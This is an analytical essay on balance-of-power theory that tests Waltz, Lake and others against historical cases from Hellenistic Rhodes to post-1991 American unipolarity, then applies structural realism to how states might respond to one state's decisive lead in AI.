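In the eastern Mediterranean, weaker states helped bring in the dominant power. For most of the third century BCE, the three kingdoms that succeeded Alexander's empire had kept one another in check: Macedon, the Seleucid kingdom in Asia, and Ptolemaic Egypt. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, which compares this system with two later ones in China, finds that the two weaker powers in a three-power system usually ally against the strongest. This is good evidence for Waltz from outside modern Europe. But the paper also finds that when one of the three suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it.

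Egypt declined suddenly in 204 BCE, when its king died and left a small child on the throne. According to the Greek historian Polybius, Philip V of Macedon and the Seleucid king Antiochus III agreed to divide Egypt's possessions. Philip campaigned in the Aegean in 201. Rhodes, an island republic, and Pergamum, a small kingdom in what is now western Turkey, fought him at sea and then sent envoys to Rome.

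Rome had just beaten Carthage and could raise more soldiers than any Greek state. Its citizens at first voted against another war but approved it in 200 BC, and a Roman army defeated Philip three years later. Arthur Eckstein, in his chapter on this crisis for Kaufman and colleagues, argues that the Greek appeals did much to bring Rome east. Other historians, notably William Harris in *War and Imperialism in Republican Rome* (1979), put more weight on the Romans' own desire for war and plunder. The two views are partly compatible, since the appeals would have been most useful to Romans who already wanted to fight.

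From Rhodes's point of view, this was sensible balancing, because Philip was close and had already attacked, whereas Rome was far away and had shown little interest in ruling Greeks. But Rhodes was helping the state that would soon dominate the whole Mediterranean, so under the group's strict definition it was bandwagoning.

For a generation the choice looked good. In 196 BC a Roman general proclaimed the Greeks free, and two years later the army went home. Rome returned to defeat Antiochus, with help from Rhodes and Pergamum, and rewarded both with territory. But in 168 BC Rome destroyed the Macedonian monarchy, and it punished Rhodes for having offered to mediate in that war. It took back most of the territory it had granted Rhodes and set up a duty-free port on the island of Delos. According to Polybius, a Rhodian envoy complained that his city's harbour revenue had fallen from a million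 drachmas to 150,000.

Also in 168, a Roman envoy met a later Seleucid king who was invading Egypt and told him to leave. When the king asked for time to think, the envoy drew a circle around him in the sand and demanded an answer before he stepped out of it. The king agreed to withdraw.

Rhodes had in effect accepted the kind of bargain Lake describes, and it benefited from it while Rome still had rivals in the region. Once those rivals were gone, Rome could treat its friends as it liked. Other weak states made similar choices. King Ahaz of Judah, according to the Bible, paid Assyria to rescue him from Damascus and Israel. Assyria conquered both, and Judah became its vassal. The people of Tlaxcala joined Cortés against the Aztecs in 1519, then lived under Spanish rule for three centuries, though on better terms than most of their neighbours.

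### East Asia from 1300 to 1900

China's neighbours lived beside a much stronger state for centuries and seldom combined against it. Korea and Vietnam sent regular missions with tribute to the Chinese emperor, who in return confirmed their kings and mostly left them to govern. Japan sent them only for a time. David Kang, who wrote the chapter on East Asia for Kaufman and colleagues, attributes the stability of this ranking to China's size, the profits of trade, Chinese identity, and the ranking itself. In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), Kang counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841. In the first, China occupied Vietnam from 1407 until the Vietnamese drove it out twenty years later, and in the second, Japan invaded Korea in the 1590s.

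The main objection is that China's neighbours deferred because it was too strong to resist. Yuan-kang Wang argues in *Harmony and War* (2011) that Chinese governments behaved much as realists would expect, attacking when strong and defending when weak. Waltz's conditions for balancing were also not met, since Korea and Vietnam together could hardly have deterred China. The lack of balancing is therefore weak evidence against Waltz, and it does not by itself show that anyone accepted China's right to lead.

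Vietnam's behaviour fits the sceptical view quite well. Just after expelling a Chinese army, its new ruler sent tribute to the emperor and asked for recognition. Vietnamese rulers called themselves kings when they wrote to China and emperors at home. They seem to have regarded deference as an easy way to avoid another invasion.

Korea is harder to explain by power alone, because Koreans felt very differently about their two successive Chinese overlords. The Ming dynasty sent armies to help Korea against Japan in the 1590s. In 1637 the Manchus, a people from northeast of China, defeated Korea and made its king transfer his tribute from the Ming to them. Seven years later they took Beijing and ruled China as the Qing dynasty. Korea sent the Qing the required missions, but in the 1650s its king secretly prepared an attack on them, which he never launched. Many Koreans went on dating private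 documents by the reign of the last Ming emperor, although the Ming could no longer reward or punish anyone, and in 1704 the court built an altar in the palace grounds for offerings to the Ming.

This is about the most direct evidence in the historical record of what a subordinate state did when its overlord was not watching. It suggests that Koreans thought the Ming had been entitled to their deference and the Qing were not. Korea still sent tribute to the Qing, so power was enough to secure its outward compliance. The difference in authority showed mainly in what Koreans did out of sight.

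Kang's count of wars also depends on whom it includes. It leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea, which came before the Manchus ruled China, and a short Qing invasion of Vietnam in 1788. It covers states that shared much of Chinese culture, but China's northern frontier was far more violent. Mongols captured a Ming emperor in battle in 1449, and the Manchus later conquered China. The rest of the region was indeed peaceful, but its states mostly agreed about rank and could not have changed it by force anyway.

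### Land powers and sea powers in Europe

The best evidence that states balance comes from Europe, where Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler each fought coalitions and lost. In a 2005 article covering the years 1495 to 1999, Jack Levy and William Thompson compared the military strength of Europe's leading land power with the alliances that other great powers formed against it. They found a strong tendency to balance once the leader held about a third of the great powers' total military capabilities. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007), which summarises that earlier work, reports no such pattern against weaker leaders.

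The pattern was different at sea. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) examined alliances for and against the world's leading sea power over the same five centuries. When sea power was more concentrated in one state, fewer and smaller coalitions formed against it. Great powers allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

Levy and Thompson explain the difference by what armies and navies can do. An army can cross a border, seize land and replace a government. A navy mostly protects trade, so other great powers may resent unfair access to markets without fearing for their existence. In August 1914, Britain had the world's largest navy but at first sent only about 100,000 soldiers to France, too few to occupy Germany. Germany mobilised more than three million men and could plausibly have occupied France. Leading sea powers are usually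 the leading economies too, so states can gain by siding with them.

There are exceptions. After Britain beat France and Spain in 1763, both countries waited for a chance to weaken it, and they found one when its American colonies rebelled. The Dutch ended up fighting Britain too. But this coalition formed when Britain was in trouble, and its members, none of which faced conquest, wanted to take back colonies and trade.

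The results on land and at sea are also less independent than they look. When Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria fought Napoleon together in 1813, their alliance was both against the leading land power and with the leading sea power. The continental states may not have minded British naval power, or they may have minded it but needed British money because a French army was nearby. If the second explanation is right, a leading sea power should meet more resistance once no land power threatens its partners. The years after 1991 offer a partial test, since the United States then led at sea with no comparable land power in Europe. It also matters whether a lead in AI would threaten other states' territory or mainly their markets.

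Even in Europe, balancing could be very slow. Prussia stayed neutral for a decade after making peace with France in 1795. Russia allied with Napoleon in 1807, and in 1810 the Austrian emperor gave him a daughter in marriage. The other four great powers did not all fight him at once until 1813, after he had lost most of his army in Russia.

### Why domination succeeds in some systems

Kaufman and colleagues collect several conditions that might explain why balances of power hold in some places and fail in others. The most familiar is the collective action problem. All the threatened states would benefit from stopping the strongest, but each would prefer the others to do the fighting.

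Suppose six states face a stronger one that they can defeat only if all six fight. If each thinks any given partner has an 80 percent chance of fighting, independently of the others, the chance that all five of its partners will fight is only about 33 percent. Joining then looks too risky, and the strong state can break the alliance by bribing just one member. If four states would be enough, the problem is instead that each can hope to be one of the two that don't fight.

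Uncertainty makes this worse. The Chinese states did not know until late which rival would become the great danger, and the alliance that ruined Qi was reasonable given what its members knew. Distance can also mislead, because a faraway state looks safer than a near one even if it is stronger, as Rome did to Rhodes.

Waltz expects weaker states to copy whatever made the leader strong, but Qin's rivals did not copy its methods, which were no secret. The obstacle was often domestic opposition. In Chu, Wu Qi tried to cut back the privileges of the nobility, and nobles murdered him in 381 BCE as soon as the king who protected him was dead. Shang Yang, the minister behind Qin's reforms, also died violently, but Qin kept his laws. States can therefore fail to imitate a successful rival even when they understand what it is doing, because the people who would lose from the change can block it.

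A conqueror must also be able to govern what it has taken. As an empire grows, it has to move its armies further and leave more soldiers behind to hold down new subjects. An efficient administration can ease this strain, which Hui notes realists often treat as a nearly automatic limit on expansion. Qin used each piece of captured territory as a base for the next campaign, and Rome drew soldiers from the Italian peoples it had defeated. But people who are strongly attached to their own community are harder to rule. Kaufman and colleagues cite the view that nationalism did much to end Europe's colonial empires after 1945, so a modern conqueror might find territory harder to govern than to take.

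Finally, the outcome depends partly on whether new powers can enter the system from outside. Russia and later the United States came into the European balance from its edges and helped to defeat states that the older powers could not have beaten alone. The Chinese states had no such powers to draw on. The Xiongnu, nomads to the north, formed an empire only after Qin had united China. That was far too late to save the conquered states, but the new empire limited how far China could expand, and from 198 BCE Han emperors paid it to keep the peace. Today's system covers the whole world, so a losing coalition can't expect a new great power to arrive from outside.

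### Few cases and disputed coding

Eight cases are enough to refute the claim that balances always form, but we could estimate from them how often balances form only if they were a fair sample. Historians know most about systems that produced great empires, partly because empires keep records and build monuments. Small states that held one another in check for centuries may have left much less evidence. Kaufman and colleagues partly address this problem by also counting decades of balance and domination in a much larger set of historical systems.

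How well the historical record supports Waltz depends heavily on whether one counts how systems ended or how many years they went without a dominant state. The Chinese system ended in conquest, which counts against him. But if Qin's clear lead began with the fall of Qi in 284 BCE, the system had by then gone about 370 of its 435 years without a single dominant state. Assyria, by contrast, dominated its region for over a century before two enemies combined to destroy it. Waltz could call that a return to balance, but many Assyrian subjects died before it happened.

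Whether a system counts as balanced or dominated can also depend on where one draws its boundaries. Rome dominated the Mediterranean, but if one includes Parthia, which destroyed a Roman army at Carrhae in 53 BCE, the same period looks more like a contest between two great powers.

The proposed conditions are plausible, but the cases can't show which matter most. Six conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, and there are only eight cases. Most of these systems also relied on farming and on armies that walked or rode. Levy and Thompson think even their findings on Europe and the wider maritime system reflect particular arrangements of the past five centuries and probably do not carry over to other systems.

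The coding also does not separate willing from forced obedience, so by that measure Korea's position was much the same under the Qing as under the Ming.

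## American preponderance after 1945 and after 1991

The United States has twice been far ahead of every other state, and historians can read much of what other governments said about this in private. From July 1945 until August 1949, it alone had nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, no other state came close to its overall strength. The first period is the nearest precedent for one state alone holding a decisive technology, but Waltz and Lake wrote decades later, knowing how it had ended. The second is a fairer test of Waltz because he published forecasts before the outcome was known.

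### What a nuclear monopoly should have led to

Waltz's reasoning predicts that the Soviet Union would put catching up ahead of almost everything else, and that other states would want atomic bombs too if they could afford them. Secondary states would lean away from the United States, which also produced perhaps half of the world's manufactured goods. Lake's theory predicts a more mixed response. States that badly needed protection would accept some American direction if the United States could convince them that it would not abuse its position. The Soviet Union, which had a huge army and little trust in Washington, would refuse.

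### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet bomb

The American government first offered to give up its nuclear monopoly, on conditions. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would itself run the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee feared that a body that only carried out inspections would not know enough to recognise a threat. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch added automatic punishment for violations, and the United States promised to eliminate its whole stockpile once the authority could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb.

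The Baruch Plan would have put an authority above states, but only for atomic energy. The two sides disagreed over the order of steps. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Five days after the United States presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal that put a ban on the bombs first. Each side wanted the other to make itself vulnerable first, and no third party could enforce the bargain, a problem Waltz calls self-help.

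The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's history calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

A fairer plan would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. The two men prepared their negotiating position carefully, and added international inspection to it after a Soviet scientist warned that they seemed to oppose any verification. But in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and thought Stalin knew that Truman would not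 give up his either.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American officials had disagreed widely about how long the Soviets would take to build one. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, expected the American lead to last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, spoke of up to twenty years. In the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

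### Why the monopoly did not bring control

For most of this period the United States had very few atomic bombs. It had nine in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in mid-1948, and a trained team needed days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

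In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro does not count these years as unipolar, because Soviet superiority in conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass offset American power. The United States also lacked decisive superiority in the sense that matters for AI. It might well have won a long war, but its friends in Europe would have been occupied again in the process.

To control the Soviet Union, the United States would also have had to threaten atomic war over matters well short of an attack on itself, and Stalin doubted that it would. He told a journalist in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces cut off the land routes to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain, but he beat the blockade by flying in supplies. The atomic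 monopoly may have made Stalin more careful, since Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes, but it did not make him obey.

Timing limits how much one can infer from this. The American stockpile was growing quickly as the monopoly ended, and by 1953 it held more than a thousand bombs. If the Soviet Union had not built a bomb until the date the CIA predicted, Stalin would have faced that arsenal with none of his own. The Soviet Union escaped American control partly because it built a bomb before the United States had a large arsenal. With AI, the outcome would depend on whether the leader could convert its lead into usable power before its rivals caught up.

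### Britain's bomb and Western Europe's request

British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs, but in August 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. When ministers discussed a British programme that October, some thought the country could not afford it. An official who was present reported that the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, said he did not want an American secretary of state to talk to any of his successors the way one had just talked to him. A small group of ministers decided in January 1947 to build the bomb, and Britain tested one in 1952.

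Britain's decision to build its own atomic bomb is good evidence for Waltz's claim that states dislike depending on others, even friendly ones. Britain was nearly bankrupt and did not fear an American attack, yet it paid to develop a weapon its closest partner already had.

Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, did more than almost anyone to bring American power into Europe. In March 1948 Britain, France and the Low Countries signed a defence treaty, largely to persuade Washington that they were worth defending. Bevin then pressed the Americans to join something larger, which led to the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad later called the American role in Western Europe an "empire by invitation".

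Waltz had written that secondary states, when free to choose, side with the weaker. Western Europe was free to choose, but it sided with the United States, which had the atomic bomb and by far the larger economy. Stephen Walt, a student of Waltz's, amended the theory to account for cases like this in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987). He argued that states balance against threat, which depends on distance, offensive forces and apparent intentions as well as on overall power. The Soviet army was in the middle of Germany, while the United States was across an ocean and had just sent most of its soldiers home. Walt's theory explains Western Europe's choice well, but it also means that a very powerful state need not provoke a coalition if others are more afraid of a nearer state.

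The treaty itself supports Lake's argument less than the invitation does. It obliges each member to respond to an attack on another, but lets each government decide what action is necessary. Lake classifies such an arrangement as an alliance. Any American authority in Europe had to come from what developed around the treaty, such as the bases and the joint command.

### The missing coalition after 1991

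In the 1990s Waltz expected other great powers to emerge and restore a balance. Other realists agreed, and some gave dates. Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that unipolarity would give way to several great powers between 2000 and 2010. He acknowledged in 2006 that he and Waltz had expected the change quickly. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who coined the phrase "unipolar moment" in 1990, thought it might last another generation. Lake's theory, by contrast, implies that most American allies should have kept their alliances and other states should have sought to join, so long as the United States limited its own freedom to abuse them.

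No military coalition formed against the United States after 1991. Most of the major powers cut their defence spending during the 1990s, and Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which had belonged to the Soviet alliance, joined NATO in 1999.

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued that balancing against the United States was late but certain. He expected unipolarity to be short-lived because dominant states wear themselves out by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because weaker states worry about a dominant state's future behavior even when it behaves well. He attributed the delay to the Cold War having left only one great power, so others had to grow before they could balance against it. Earlier great wars had left several great powers, which could quickly form a new balance.

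He expected China to grow fastest, at 7 to 9 percent a year for another decade or more, which would double its economy every eight to ten years. He also argued that China needed very few missiles to deter the United States. It had only five to seven that could reach almost any American target and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast, but he thought no president would risk losing Seattle and San Francisco in the hope of destroying every missile on the ground. Japan and Europe were also candidates, though Europe only if it learned to act as one.

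Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, had already argued the opposite, that unipolarity would be both durable and peaceful because the United States' lead was too large to close. On this account, every system has a concentration of power beyond which no state will accept the burden of opposing the leader. Wohlforth's chapter in *America Unrivaled* (2002) places the United States well past that threshold. It accounted for 55 percent of the seven strongest states' military spending, 80 percent of their military research and development, and 43 percent of their economic output, while spending only 3 to 4 percent of its economy on defence. Geography also helped, because China, Russia and Japan are neighbours and worry about one another, while the United States is far from all three.

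Waltz looked at growth rates and at how small a force is enough to deter, while Wohlforth looked at shares of the total at one moment. Wohlforth's figures also suggest that the gap was easier to close than he implied. If the United States was spending 3.5 percent of its output on defence, the other six states were together spending about 2.2 percent of theirs, and they could have matched the American total by raising that to about 2.6 percent. The calculation is rough, and equal budgets would not have bought equal forces for many years, because the United States had accumulated ships, aircraft and bases over decades. The six could have found the money, but they had no reason to spend it together, partly because four of them were American allies.

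Nuclear weapons, which Wohlforth deliberately set aside, are another part of the explanation. Russia and China could each deter an American invasion without allies, so they could dislike American power without fearing for their survival. Weaker states were less secure. Monteiro points out that the United States was at war in 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War, against Iraq twice, Serbia and Afghanistan, none of which had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006, seems to have concluded that nuclear weapons would help protect it. It could not hope to match the United States, but it could make an attack too dangerous, which is balancing of a kind. This strategy would work less well if AI made such arsenals vulnerable.

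Unipolarity might also end because the leading state tires of its role. In *America Unrivaled*, Charles Kupchan argues that American interest in running the world was already fading in the 1990s. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on a resolution endorsing the bombing, although no American had died in the campaign.

### Soft balancing

When the United States prepared to invade Iraq in 2003, France, Germany and Russia opposed it at the United Nations, and some scholars thought this was the balancing against American power that had so far been missing. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, accepts that the second-rank powers had mostly given up hard balancing, meaning alliances and arms races directed at the United States. But Paul argues that they were using soft balancing, which relies on milder methods such as temporary coalitions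 and obstruction in international institutions. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, warns that soft balancing could lay the basis for hard balancing if the Bush administration kept up its aggressive policies.

The difficulty is to tell soft balancing from ordinary disagreement. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, propose a sensible test. An action counts only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. They then ask whether economic interest, regional security, disagreement over policy or domestic politics can explain the same behaviour, and they examine four cases:

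| Case | A likelier motive than fear of American power |
|---|---|
| Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme | A reactor contract worth about $800 million to a struggling industry |
| Russia's partnerships with China and India | Arms sales, and quiet borders |
| European military cooperation | Doubt that the United States would keep policing Europe |
| Opposition to the Iraq war | A belief that the war was unwise, and a German election in 2002 |

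They conclude that soft balancing explains none of them. The European case damages the idea most. Kupchan reports that the European Union redoubled its efforts after Kosovo because its leaders had seen how reluctant the Americans were to fight there. Those leaders feared too little American power in Europe, which is the opposite of the fear that leads states to balance.

The Iraq case is less clear. President Jacques Chirac of France often said he wanted a multipolar world, and this probably shouldn't be dismissed as talk. But French governments had been obstructing American policy long before unipolarity. As Brooks and Wohlforth note, France left NATO's military command in 1966 and bought up American gold in the same decade. Later events also count against Pape's warning. France returned to the military command in 2009, and German relations with Washington recovered. Only Russia moved towards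 real confrontation, and its quarrels with the United States over Ukraine and Georgia would explain this without a general theory.

### Whether allies accepted American authority

Lake argues instead that no coalition formed because many of the states Waltz expected to balance had accepted American authority and benefited from it. American arrangements with other states were extensive. Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, counts American access to more than 1,000 facilities in over 140 countries. Some allies also gave up decisions that states normally keep for themselves. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. South Korea left wartime command of its forces to an American general for more than seventy years, although since 1978 the general has answered to both governments.

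A realist can accept all of this and still deny that it amounts to authority, because sovereign states can make bargains that limit what they may do without becoming subordinates. A country that leases out a base is no more subordinate to its tenant than a landlord is. Waltz notes that Europeans had their own reasons to prefer an outside leader, and quotes a diplomat: "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own."

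Allies were able to end these arrangements when they wanted to, which supports the realist. De Gaulle told American forces to leave France in 1966, and they were gone within about a year. In 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a new lease on the naval base at Subic Bay by twelve votes to eleven, and the Americans left. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, the Soviet Union invaded. But Lake's theory also allows a subordinate to withdraw its consent, so the right to leave shows only that the United States was not ruling by force, and not whether the relationship rested on authority or a contract.

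Unwelcome orders are more informative, and Taiwan received a very unwelcome one in the 1970s, when the United States pressed it to give up research that could lead to a nuclear weapon. Taiwan promised in 1976 to do so but continued in secret until 1988, when one of its nuclear scientists fled to the United States with the details and Washington forced it to shut down the programme. A government that stopped only when it was caught gave way because it depended on the Americans, not because it thought they had a right to decide the matter.

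Germany's conduct in 2003 suggests a stronger sense of obligation. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had won re-election partly by opposing the Iraq war, and he sent no troops. Yet his government let American forces use their bases in Germany and German airspace for the war, and assigned thousands of its own soldiers to guard the bases. Schröder said Germany had duties to its allies. He may also have wanted to limit the damage to relations with the United States, and a treaty duty is not quite a duty to obey the stronger party. Still, Germany kept to an obligation at some political harm to its government, when the United States was unlikely to punish it severely for refusing.

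American authority therefore seems to have been real in a few narrow matters of military organisation, but much weaker over the larger question of when to fight. Wohlforth's view is surprisingly close to Lake's. He describes the system as anarchic in law and hierarchical in fact, but argues that other states more easily accept a leader's role as legitimate when it leads in everything. Lake's bargain implies that such dominance makes the role harder to accept, because a leader with no rivals is harder to restrain. The allies' experience does not settle this, since the United States was strong in both periods and its allies could always tell its forces to leave.

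### Whether China's rise vindicates Waltz

Lind (2024) argues that the world is bipolar again. Lind takes an accepted list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 and works out how strong a state had to be to count as one. Many qualified with a quarter or a third of the leading state's output. The Soviet Union had only about 44 percent of American output at its peak, but its rivalry with the United States absorbed American diplomacy and military planning for decades. China now exceeds the Soviet level on most measures. If Lind is right, Wohlforth used too strict a standard when he looked for a state that could match the United States.

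Others argue that the system is still unipolar. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, found the United States still well ahead and balancing largely absent. *Unipolarity is not over yet* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a measure of advanced military capabilities, though it allows that bipolarity may come. A reply to Brooks and Wohlforth at the Cato Institute objects that any balancing against the United States shows that the system is no longer unipolar. This makes Waltz's forecast impossible to test, because if a system stops being unipolar as soon as anyone balances, nobody could ever observe balancing in a unipolar system.

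Waltz deserves credit for picking China in 2000, when its economy was still smaller than Japan's at market exchange rates. His growth forecast was, if anything, too low for the following decade. But a theory of balancing has to explain why China became strong, and fear of the United States was not the main reason. China grew by exporting goods, above all to Americans, and the United States supported its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Economists would expect a poor country with a capable government to grow quickly whether or not one state dominated the world. Waltz himself wrote that China would become a great power "even without trying very hard", which does not fit well with the idea that it was balancing.

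A better measure of China's balancing is how much of its new wealth it spent on arms. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's military budget stayed at around 2 percent of its output or a little below from the late 1990s onwards. Its forces became far larger mostly because its economy did. But much of what China bought, such as missiles for sinking aircraft carriers, makes sense only against the United States. China has therefore been balancing internally, but without urgency. It has done less to balance externally. It declared a partnership with "no limits" with Russia in February 2022, but the two have no mutual defence treaty, and several of China's neighbours have moved closer to the United States. The Philippines, for example, agreed in 2014 to let American forces back.

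Waltz's forecast is hard to assess mainly because it has no date. Suppose it means a 50 percent chance in any decade that a military coalition forms against a dominant state, while a sceptic puts the chance at 10 percent. The chance of seeing no coalition in three decades is then 12.5 percent on Waltz's view and about 73 percent on the sceptic's, so the absence of one from 1991 to 2021 would favour the sceptic by nearly six to one. If Waltz's figure is 20 percent, the ratio falls to about 1.4 to one. Since Waltz names no figure, his supporters can choose one low enough to fit the record. But if the figure is so low that thirty years without a coalition barely count against the theory, the eventual formation of one would be only weak evidence for it.

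Waltz also defends his theory by calling it a "numerical fallacy" to think that balancing must be more common than bandwagoning for the theory to be true. In a 1996 article he claimed, as some of his followers do, that the theory explains why balances of power result but does not necessarily predict that states will try to balance. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that this would make the theory extremely difficult to test, and that Waltz did predict balancing against the United States.

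Waltz predicted that a country with the economy of a great power becomes a great power "sooner or later, usually sooner", and that a country that refuses is an anomaly and will find its refusal hard to sustain. He expected Japan's reluctance about nuclear weapons to fade as memories of the war did. A quarter of a century later, Japan had no nuclear weapons, and Lind still lists both Japan and Germany as countries with great-power economies that seem unlikely to build the forces to match. Lake can explain this easily, since both have lived under American protection since the 1950s, which let them specialise in other things. Waltz can say that they were saving money while the protection lasted. Both explanations imply that Japan and Germany would arm if they stopped trusting the American guarantee, so their restraint is stronger evidence against Waltz's timetable than for American authority.

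## Structural realist predictions for decisive AI superiority

Structural realists developed their theory for great powers that could check one another. Waltz and Mearsheimer say little about what states should do once one of them could defeat all the others, so predictions for that case have to come from the theory's premises. Other states have a motive to resist one state's lead in AI, and they would still have it after the lead became decisive, but by then they would have lost most of their means of resisting.

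### Before the lead is decisive

Waltz expects states to imitate whatever makes the strongest successful, so his theory predicts that rivals will build their own chip factories and data centres, train their own models and put them to military use. It also predicts that they will steal what they can't develop quickly, as Soviet spies did at Los Alamos during the Second World War. Theft may work even better with AI than with nuclear weapons, because a trained model is a computer file, while a state that steals a bomb design still has to produce the fissile material. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

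Other states should ally against the leader as its AI lead grows. Waltz warned in his 1988 essay *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that a state's excessive strength may lead others to arm and "pool their efforts against the dominant state". Alliances limit their members' freedom, so states have reason to wait until the danger is clear. They may wait longer if the leader's AI seems to threaten their markets rather than their territory, since European states rarely allied against the leading sea power.

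Sabotage and preventive war (attacking now to avoid a worse position later) are the most dangerous responses, and a sensible state would try them only if it expected other responses to fail. Waltz and Mearsheimer would probably disagree about how soon a state would reach that point. In Waltz's theory the leading state might stop once it felt safe, whereas in Mearsheimer's it would press on towards complete superiority, which gives its rivals reason to act earlier.

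In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning to argue against a US race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But if China's government understands it too, it has a strong reason to stop an American project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman find only three situations in which China wouldn't try. China might not realise what is at stake, but the case for racing assumes that it does. The United States might keep the project secret, which they think is impossible at the scale required. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but then the United States could easily lose.

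### How long the chance to balance would last

An invented example shows how quickly rivals could lose the ability to balance against a leading state. Suppose the leader has 50 units of usable power and two rivals have 30 each. Neither rival can match the leader alone, but together they have 60 units. If AI doubles the leader's power every year while each rival's power grows by 25 percent, then after one year the leader has 100 units and the rivals have only 75 combined.

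After *t* years the leader has 50 × 2^*t* units and the rivals together have 60 × 1.25^*t*. The two are equal when 1.6^*t* = 1.2, after about 0.39 years, or a little under five months. After one year the leader has 100 units and the rivals have 75. After three years it has 400 and they have 117. The threat to the rivals is therefore much greater in the third year than in the first month, when they were much more able to counter it.

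Five months is very little time for diplomacy. France and Russia took from 1891 to 1894 to complete their alliance. The North Atlantic Treaty came about thirteen months after the smaller European treaty that preceded it, even though its members were mostly on good terms already. The rivals therefore have reason to look for ways of gaining time:

| Change to the example | Time until the leader equals its rivals combined |
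|---|---|
| None | Under 5 months |
| Sabotage cuts the leader's growth to 50 percent a year | 12 months |
| A third rival with 30 units joins the alliance | 15 months |
| Theft raises the rivals' growth to 75 percent a year | 16 months |

These figures help explain why structural realists would expect theft and sabotage as well as alliances. The alliance would also be fragile, because if either rival stays out, the other has only 30 units against the leader's 50 and no window. Each may also suspect that the first to make a deal with the leader will get the best terms, so the alliance could collapse well before the five months are up.

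The example probably understates the length of the window in one respect. A coalition doesn't have to equal the leader to deter it, because attacking usually takes more than a slight advantage. If the leader needed three times its rivals' combined power to defeat them with acceptable losses, it would have to wait about two years and nine months. For most of that time, the rivals would be too weak to win a war but could still inflict unacceptable losses on the leader.

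The assumption that power doubles every year is also open to doubt. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025) that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, and that putting the weapon to military use then takes thousands of further decisions by people with different interests. Better AI would not remove their disagreements. If so, a state could be years ahead in AI while its usable power grew much more slowly, and its rivals would have longer to respond.

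### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025) is the best-known AI strategy paper to use this logic. It starts from anarchy and self-help, as Waltz does, and distinguishes two kinds of lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most matters but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A "strategic monopoly", which is close to decisive AI superiority, would remove that threat too.

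Hendrycks and colleagues argue that other great powers would not wait for a rival to gain a strategic monopoly. A rival that controlled a superintelligent AI could dominate them, and one that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Both risks would give them reason to disable the project first. They would start with espionage and covert interference, and attack openly only if those failed. A government that expected this response would not start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

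They also reject two other strategies on realist grounds. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and neither side could check that the other had stopped. An American project to monopolise superintelligence would fail because China would not wait for it to succeed.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would have been hard to mistake for anything else and would have left the victim with little to lose by responding. A state that threatens sabotage has to act on a forecast, before anyone has attacked it, and against a country that can still hit back. Its threat therefore depends on good intelligence and a willingness to take the first hostile step.

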